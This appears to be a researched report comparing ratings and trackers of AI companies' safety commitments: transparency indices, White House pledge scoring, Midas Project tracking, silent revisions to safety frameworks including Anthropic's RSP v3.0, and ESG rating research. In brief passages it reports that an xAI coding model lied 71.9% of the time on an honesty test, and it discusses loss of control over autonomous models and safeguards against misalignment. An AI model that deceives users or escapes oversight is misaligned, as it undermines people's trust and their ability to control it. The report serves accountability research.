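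One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the extent of harm. The institute says benchmarks miss harms such as psychosis associated with AI use, damage to education and the environment, and the concentration of power. Many of these harms are difficult to measure or to trace to a particular company. The first edition included an indicator on carbon offsets, but the institute dropped it the following year.

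The domain also has no indicator for how many people use a product. If two chatbots fail equally often, the one with a hundred times as many users will probably harm far more people, but the two companies could get the same grade.

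## Stanford researchers' yes-or-no scoring of transparency and White House pledges

Researchers at Stanford University and their collaborators break broad demands, such as openness about training data, into narrow indicators. A company gets 1 point on an indicator if public evidence satisfies it and 0 if not. Graders therefore make much smaller decisions than reviewers for the AI Safety Index, who each assign one letter grade to a whole domain of evidence.

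Two graders are more likely to agree on a yes-or-no question than on a letter grade, but agreement also depends heavily on the wording. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two graders mark 1,300 items independently. The graders agreed on 89%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had answered at random. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on 480 items in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and their graders agreed on only 76%. The first team wrote its questions with grading in mind, while the second took its wording from a White House document that was often vague. Both teams settled disagreements by discussion.

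The drawback of yes-or-no scoring is that a near miss counts the same as doing nothing. In the pledge study, Google got the point for reporting its model's limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI's system card for o1 described several safety challenges, but the graders didn't consider the description comprehensive and gave the company zero. On SaferAI's seven-step scale, both companies might have scored near the middle.

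### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general model that developers can adapt for many products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced 100 indicators of how much companies reveal about such models, to encourage them to reveal more. The 2025 edition has 34 "upstream" indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labor and energy; 30 on the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 "downstream" indicators on how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

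For the first edition, in October 2023, the team collected public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies contest their scores. The average was 37 out of 100. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. Fourteen of the 19 companies it contacted submitted one. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose to 58.

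For the third edition, in December 2025, the team contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write reports. The team compiled reports for six others it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. An AI agent helped the team search for information. For the average company, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators and missed something on eight. People checked everything it found. The team then sent all 13 companies their initial scores, and the companies' corrections and clarifications raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

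| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | No |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | No |
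| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | No |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | No |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

### How much transparency declined

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but much of the fall came from changes in which companies the team scored. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only six points, from about 55 to about 49. Among companies that wrote their own reports, as every company did in 2024, the average fell from 58 to 54.

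Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators, keeping only nine of the original 100, deriving 36 from older ones and writing 55 new ones. Many are stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. It also has to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a test that outsiders can reproduce. A few indicators are easier. For example, a company now has to disclose only its five largest sources of data instead of all of them. A company could therefore disclose as much as it did in 2024 and get a different score.

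The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used for training. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had for Llama 2. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

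Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because the team scored an openly released model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and Mistral didn't write its own report the second time. Companies that wrote reports averaged 54 in 2025, while the others averaged 25. Part of that gap exists because companies can include unpublished information in their reports. But companies without reports also averaged 3.5 points out of 6, against 4.6 for those with reports, on indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or released code, so they were probably less open to begin with.

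Transparency got worse at several leading companies, but the drop from 58 to 41 greatly exaggerates how much the same companies changed. IBM and Writer improved substantially, even under the stricter indicators.

### Why IBM came first

IBM has the highest score in the Index's history, but METR doesn't count it among the companies with a safety framework. Both can be true because the Index gives points for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. A company earns the point for energy use by publishing the figure, however large, and the point for risk thresholds by saying when it would consider a risk unacceptable, even if the threshold is reckless. On some indicators, a company can now earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

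Most of the indicators also have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM scored 49 points more than Anthropic, and at least 31 of those came from the upstream indicators, which cover data, computing power and cost. IBM got all 34 upstream points, and Anthropic got at most three.

The ranking changes if we count only the ten indicators on a model's risks and safeguards. IBM still leads with nine points, followed by Anthropic and OpenAI with seven each. This moves OpenAI up from seventh overall, while Writer, second overall, gets four. Even these indicators award points for publishing information. IBM earned one for describing how it prevents theft of its model weights, although it lets anyone download the weights of its main model.

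A company outside the frontier also has less to lose by being open. IBM told the team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and such a model probably contains few secrets a rival would want. Google refused to give figures for computing power because it thought competitors could use them to work out its methods. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little about their training data.

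Wan and colleagues also suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risk when they build it into their products. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Amazon scored only 39, however, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness. The effort companies put into their answers also matters. IBM formatted almost all its answers like the examples the team had supplied.

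Transparency is useful for safety because outsiders can't check a test that a company keeps secret. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models' risks before release and published the results with the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Outsiders can begin to examine these companies' safety claims, but the findings don't show which company's model is safest.

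### From recommended practices to pledges

The Leverhulme Centre's Cambridge-led review of October 2023 had already compared six companies with 42 practices, but the British government had only suggested those practices, so a company that didn't follow one hadn't necessarily broken a promise.

Seven companies made the White House pledges in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The pledges carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, leaving out journalism and leaks.

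The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Apple signed only five months before the deadline, so it had much less time than the others to publish evidence.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
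| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of a company's total, while protecting model weights makes up only 10%. The White House did not set these proportions, which result from how the researchers divided up the text.

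The average score for weight security is 23% in the researchers' detailed results and 17% in their summary because they scored Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software, differently in each. In the detailed results, they gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. In the summary, they counted it as zero. No company that develops its own models got all three points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two each, and ten companies besides Palantir got none.

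Meta and IBM were among those ten, but they release the weights of their main models. The pledge covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so it applies to those models only before release. A company may also have good security that it doesn't describe in public. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed measures against theft of their weights, partly because some published new information for the Index. The two studies cover different companies, so the results don't show how much security improved.

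Default points affected the watermarking score even more. Eight companies got all four points because their main models didn't produce audio or images. Half of Palantir's 14 points were defaults of one kind or the other. Leaving out the indicators that didn't apply to a company lowers the overall average from 53% to about 49%.

### What a zero means in the pledge study

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence. The company may still have kept its pledge, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The researchers argue that companies making such prominent public promises should still show how they keep them. That is reasonable, but it makes the study partly another measure of transparency.

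The pledges were also vague. Companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, without defining the word. The researchers used the White House's wording for the indicator but set their own standard for meeting it. A company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard.

For external red-teaming, the researchers wanted evidence of an organized effort by independent experts. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for taking part in a public red-teaming event. IBM had hired an outside company to test its models but got zero because it published too little about the work. A hired specialist may well test a model more thoroughly than a public event would, but the available evidence about IBM's test was harder to judge.

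Wang and colleagues also gave companies points for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the pledge's purpose. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Giving credit this way made the scores more consistent, but it means a high total can hide a serious failure.

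Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success precisely and apply only to companies for which they make sense, and that companies report publicly on what they have done. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its promises, but don't treat the page as proof that the company kept them.

### Frontier Model Forum membership, size and business model

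The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies set up to work on frontier safety. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because forum members earned two of the 30 points for being members. Wang and colleagues counted membership as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and that it belonged to a group that exchanged sensitive information about risks. Without those two indicators, members still lead by about 73% to 42%. Removing default points instead would widen the original gap, since companies outside the forum received most of them.

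Company size and business model could also explain the result. The table sorts the companies by both.

| Group | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| Large technology companies outside the forum | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Adobe 37%, Apple 13% | 41% |
| Smaller model developers | Cohere 43%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% | 39% |
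| Data and software specialists | Palantir 47%, Scale AI 40% | 43% |

Forum members both work at the frontier and have the money for large safety and policy teams. Size alone wasn't enough for a high score. Apple and Nvidia, among the largest companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%, while OpenAI and Anthropic outscored every technology giant. Building models wasn't enough either, since the three smaller developers did no better than companies in other businesses.

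The pledges also suited these six companies especially well. All of them signed in July 2023, when the text applied to models more powerful than any then available. When the White House added companies with other kinds of business, it changed the pledges to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Inflection, the only other company to sign in July, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early didn't produce the high scores.

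The forum may still have helped, for example through its technical reports on safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024 and had the lowest scores of the six, which is consistent with membership improving scores over time, but they may have scored lower for other reasons. Scores from before and after they joined would be better evidence, but Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once.

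In the 2025 Transparency Index, forum members had no such advantage. The five that Wan and colleagues scored averaged 38, while the other eight companies averaged 42. IBM scored 60 points higher than OpenAI in the Index, after scoring 30 percentage points lower in the pledge study. The pledges covered red-teaming and sharing information on risks, which frontier developers were already doing and had reason to publicize. The Index also covers training data and computing power, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

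## Tracking whether companies keep and change their commitments

A rating describes a company at one point in time, but the company can later break or rewrite its commitments. The Midas Project records these cases individually, and Zhu has measured how much companies disclose when they revise their safety frameworks.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had until February 10, 2025 to put their frameworks in place. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which gave each company a letter grade and checked whether it had publicly met every component of the pledge. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, lists red-teaming models, protecting model weights and publishing a framework for severe risks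 among those components. The framework also had to set thresholds that would trigger specific safeguards.

Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten that missed at least one component.

Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline, so Midas checked more than whether a document existed. xAI released a draft on the day of the deadline, but it was largely placeholders. Midas also found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, which helps explain why a company could meet every component and still get no better than a B-.

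The verdicts required judgment because some frameworks contained broad exceptions. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Graders could therefore disagree about whether such a document was a framework or just a statement of intentions.

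### What Watchtower records

Midas's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to companies' policies and also covers cases in which a company seems to have ignored its policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes about Watchtower's findings and describes several of these cases.

On August 20, 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company defended the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's June 2026 framework no longer contained the numerical limit, and Zhu found no published account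 of that revision.

In the other example, Google had promised to evaluate any model update that brought "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told Midas that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which the timing makes plausible but doesn't prove.

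xAI's case is the stronger evidence of a broken promise, because anyone can compare 71.9% with a limit of 50%. To judge Google's, an outsider would need to know which model was running and what the additional tests covered.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Midas argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

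OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's interpretation reflects what the company originally intended, a safeguard that depends on an ability the company can't reliably measure may never take effect. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the text before the release, though critics might then have accused it of weakening the framework to suit the model.

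If Midas is right about the framework, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. Gallagher discusses SB 53 only as background and doesn't argue that OpenAI violated it. Her evidence gives serious grounds to dispute whether OpenAI followed its policy, but doesn't establish that the company broke the law. As she points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

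### How Zhu counted silent changes

Readers can't learn from a log of individual cases how often companies leave changes out of their announcements. To measure this, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' announcements, changelogs (lists of what changed between versions) and redlines (copies of the text with every change marked).

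Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and produced 710 records of commitments that a company had kept, changed, dropped or added. A commitment could range from a firm "must" to a tentative "may". A change counted as material if it affected any of six things: what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result of a test.

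For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision. These three changes, which all weakened a commitment, show how the coding worked.

| Change | Company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | The changelog gives both phrases | Announced |
| Microsoft cut discussions of possible improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
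| OpenAI replaced a promise to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party testing | None of the changelog's twelve items covers it | Silent |

The silent revision rate has two forms. The strict form counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient form does not:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

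Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partially announced changes, is 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392).

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, the least disclosure of any company. It therefore has no silent revision rate, and the headline figure leaves out its 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

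### Which changes companies left out

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
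| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |

Lists did slightly better than narrative accounts, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. Longer accounts weren't clearly better either. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, though eight revisions are too few to measure this precisely.

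Zhu also found that, across all twelve revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. If a change made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Neither figure includes the 173 commitments that companies added. If we count every addition as an improvement, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Companies weakened old commitments while adding many new ones, and we can't tell from the count alone whether the additions made up for the weakenings.

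Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies omitted weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but they were more likely to mention a weakened commitment without making clear that they had weakened it. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. One level had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but Google DeepMind replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates".

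### How reliable the rates are

Zhu wrote the codebook and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then had Claude models repeat the coding three times, recode the 249 disputed records without access to the earlier codes, and code a separate sample of 50. These checks can reveal inconsistent coding, but models following the same codebook may all repeat the codebook's mistakes.

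The coders often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. On the fifty-record sample, agreement on the announcement codes fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed records. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because most of the recoded changes went from silent to partially announced, and the strict rate counts both the same way.

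Claude coded the policy of its own developer, Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 42% of the changes used to calculate the headline rate. Without those revisions, the strict rate would be 66%, so the main result doesn't depend on how Claude coded them.

The rate also depends on how finely a coder divides the text into commitments. If a company announces a change to a whole section in one line, splitting that section into more commitments can make the company look less open. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There are no similar figures for other industries, so we can't say whether 64% is unusually high.

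None of this is evidence that companies meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may describe the themes of a revision and overlook individual sentences. That could explain why changelogs omit so many changes, but it doesn't easily explain why companies are vaguer about changes that weaken their commitments. Zhu suggests that companies may be more eager to describe new measures than loosened ones, but draws no conclusion about intent.

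### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026 made 86 material changes, more than any other revision Zhu traced. Fifty-six of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 added something new. Anthropic announced 28 of the changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of silent changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is therefore 67% (58 of 86).

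Zhu counted more than 14,000 words but only three separate items in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) to record the differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0 consists of two sentences, which describe the update as a comprehensive rewrite and refer readers to the announcement.

Anthropic did not announce that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document with less specific wording. Version 2.2 had required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective computing power grew fourfold or after six months of improvements. Anthropic announced that it would now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

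The most controversial change was to the pause commitment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training any model capable enough to need stronger security until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

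- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to keep going would be strongest. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, adds that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments that still apply regardless of what its competitors do.

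Zhu counts the end of the old pause commitment as announced, because Anthropic explained that it was replacing promises it might not be able to keep on its own. This reading is generous, since the announcement doesn't use the word "pause".

Anthropic had weakened the commitment earlier without saying so in its changelog. In version 1.0, it promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. Yet in the changelog, Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

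### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic said it restructured the policy because its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to build. It gave the example of protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

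The policy itself also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that a company that stopped training frontier models would lose its credibility to talk about risks.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force the company to stop. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he conceded that the policy could easily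 give the impression of a binding promise.

The old commitment did have an escape clause. Williams and Freund found that version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From version 2.0 onwards, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could relax if competitors lacked them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards for future models and promises stronger ones only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

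Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they think the new Risk Reports make up for some of the loss. In these reports, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to proceed. But Anthropic still writes the reports itself, and it must commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

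Critics dispute how much choice Anthropic had. Transformer argues that it would be more accurate for Anthropic to say it "will not" commit to certain practices on its own than that it "cannot." This criticism is fair about pausing, since a company can always stop training a model, however much it would lose by doing so. It is less fair about security against state hackers, which may be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

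Anthropic provides some of the best evidence for the old approach. It reports that having to comply with the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. A firm requirement apparently changed what the company did, at least when it was achievable. Anthropic hopes its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, will have a similar effect, but describes the goals as nonbinding.

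### Conditional promises at other companies

Other companies have made their safeguards depend on competitors. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, and disclosed this in its changelog. That September, Google DeepMind added a provision allowing it to consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

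In April 2026, Meta replaced its rule against releasing high-risk models with permission to deploy them if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Under the old rule, Meta was also supposed to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so the practical difference may be smaller than the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" suggests.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace then becomes a reason to loosen them further. The timing fits this account, but companies also had other reasons to revise their frameworks, including new laws and experience with the first versions. The revisions are stronger evidence that companies' promises have become more conditional than they are of the cause.

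### What a redline can and can't do

A redline marks every edit, so readers don't miss changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). These include all four revisions since version 3.0, but not version 3.0 itself.

To test how much a redline helps, Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Five of the 61 commitments had changed materially, and the redline marked all five. Without it, two of those changes would have counted as silent under the strict reading, despite Anthropic's changelog and version history.

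But readers still have to work out which edits matter. Six of the 15 passages marked in that redline were editorial changes, such as a new date or version number. Two of the material changes had no explanation of whether they made the policy stricter or looser. A redline of a comprehensive rewrite like version 3.0 would mark almost the whole document, and a reader would have to do much of Zhu's work to find the weakened commitments.

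Readers can also miss a redline. In May 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise to define its next set of safety standards, ASL-4, before reaching ASL-3. The main version history didn't flag the change, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it, and the newsletter later updated its article to say so. Anthropic also listed the change in its March 2025 changelog entry.

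Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A list would make the important changes easier to find, and a redline would help readers catch anything the company left out or described misleadingly.

Both depend on companies keeping the old versions available and giving each new version its own number. By March 28, 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, has a changelog covering four versions. The company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed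 but can't compare the texts.

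## What ESG ratings and corporate accountability indices show about rating companies

Safety ratings of AI companies are only a few years old, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond to them over time. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct date from the 1980s, so researchers have had decades to study how well these ratings agree with each other, how accurate they are and whether companies improve because of them.

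Raters sell ESG scores mainly to investors. Their early customers included religious organizations that wanted to screen the companies they invested in. The American rater KLD, whose scores underlie much of the research, started in 1990. Large financial data companies later bought many of the early raters. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had promised to take ESG information into account.

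### How much ESG raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the scores that six leading raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. For credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation is 0.99.

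With a correlation of 0.54, raters can still disagree widely about individual companies. Some companies that Sustainalytics placed in the top 10% scored below average with other raters. Two investors who each wanted only the best companies could therefore buy quite different portfolios if they used different raters. The raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social conduct and 0.53 for the environment.

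Berg and colleagues give two reasons why credit raters agree much more than ESG raters do. A default is a fairly clear event, while people disagree about what good ESG conduct is. Companies also follow mature standards in financial reporting, but they had broad discretion over what to report about ESG.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can disagree about a company because they consider different factors, measure the same factor differently, or give it different weight.

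| Attribute | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | +20 | 50% | +10 | 40% |
| Labor practices | 0 | 30% | 0 | 60% |
| Lobbying | +10 | 20% | Not covered | – |
| Total | +12 | | +4 | |

The 8-point difference between the totals breaks down as follows:

- **Scope: 2 points.** Only rater A covers lobbying, which adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 points to its total.
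- **Measurement: 4.5 points.** The raters disagree about the company's pollution, perhaps because A looks at emissions and B at fines. If both gave pollution a weight of 45%, halfway between their actual weights, this disagreement would produce a difference of (20 − 10) × 0.45 = 4.5 points.
- **Weight: 1.5 points.** The rest of the difference arises because A gives pollution more weight than B does.

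To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They then estimated the category weights that best reproduced each rater's totals. These weights explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings. For each pair of raters, they estimated a shared set of weights statistically instead of taking the midpoint as in the example. They then calculated how much each source contributed to the differences across all 924 companies.

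On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The split varied a lot between pairs of raters. Scope explained 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which had bought KLD and probably used very similar data. Measurement explained 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv. When Berg and colleagues used a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement on average, but weight still mattered little.

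The small contribution of weight is surprising because the raters had very different priorities. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labor practices. A likely explanation is that a company that scored well in one category tended to score well in others with the same rater. If a company's category scores are all similar, changing their weights hardly affects its total.

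Berg and colleagues call this pattern a rater effect, or halo effect. It explained about 15% of the variation in category scores after they accounted for which company and category a rater was scoring. They suggest it may arise because analysts specialize in companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company marks it generously on everything. They also learned that some raters won't give a good mark on an item to a company that left the matching question blank, however well it performs. Because these errors aren't random, averaging several ratings won't remove them all.

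Raters sometimes disagreed even on facts anyone could look up, such as whether the same person was both chief executive and chair of the board. An investor who dislikes a rater's weights can change them, but needs better data to correct a bad measurement.

Disagreement between raters also weakens companies' incentive to improve. A company may spend money to raise its score with one rater and find that its score with another doesn't change. If a company ties executives' pay to a single rating, they may raise that rating while neglecting the conduct it is supposed to represent.

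### Warnings were more accurate than praise

Raters can also agree and all be wrong, so researchers have compared ratings with what companies did. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, checked KLD's environmental ratings against companies' pollution and environmental violations. KLD gave companies separate marks for "concerns" and "strengths".

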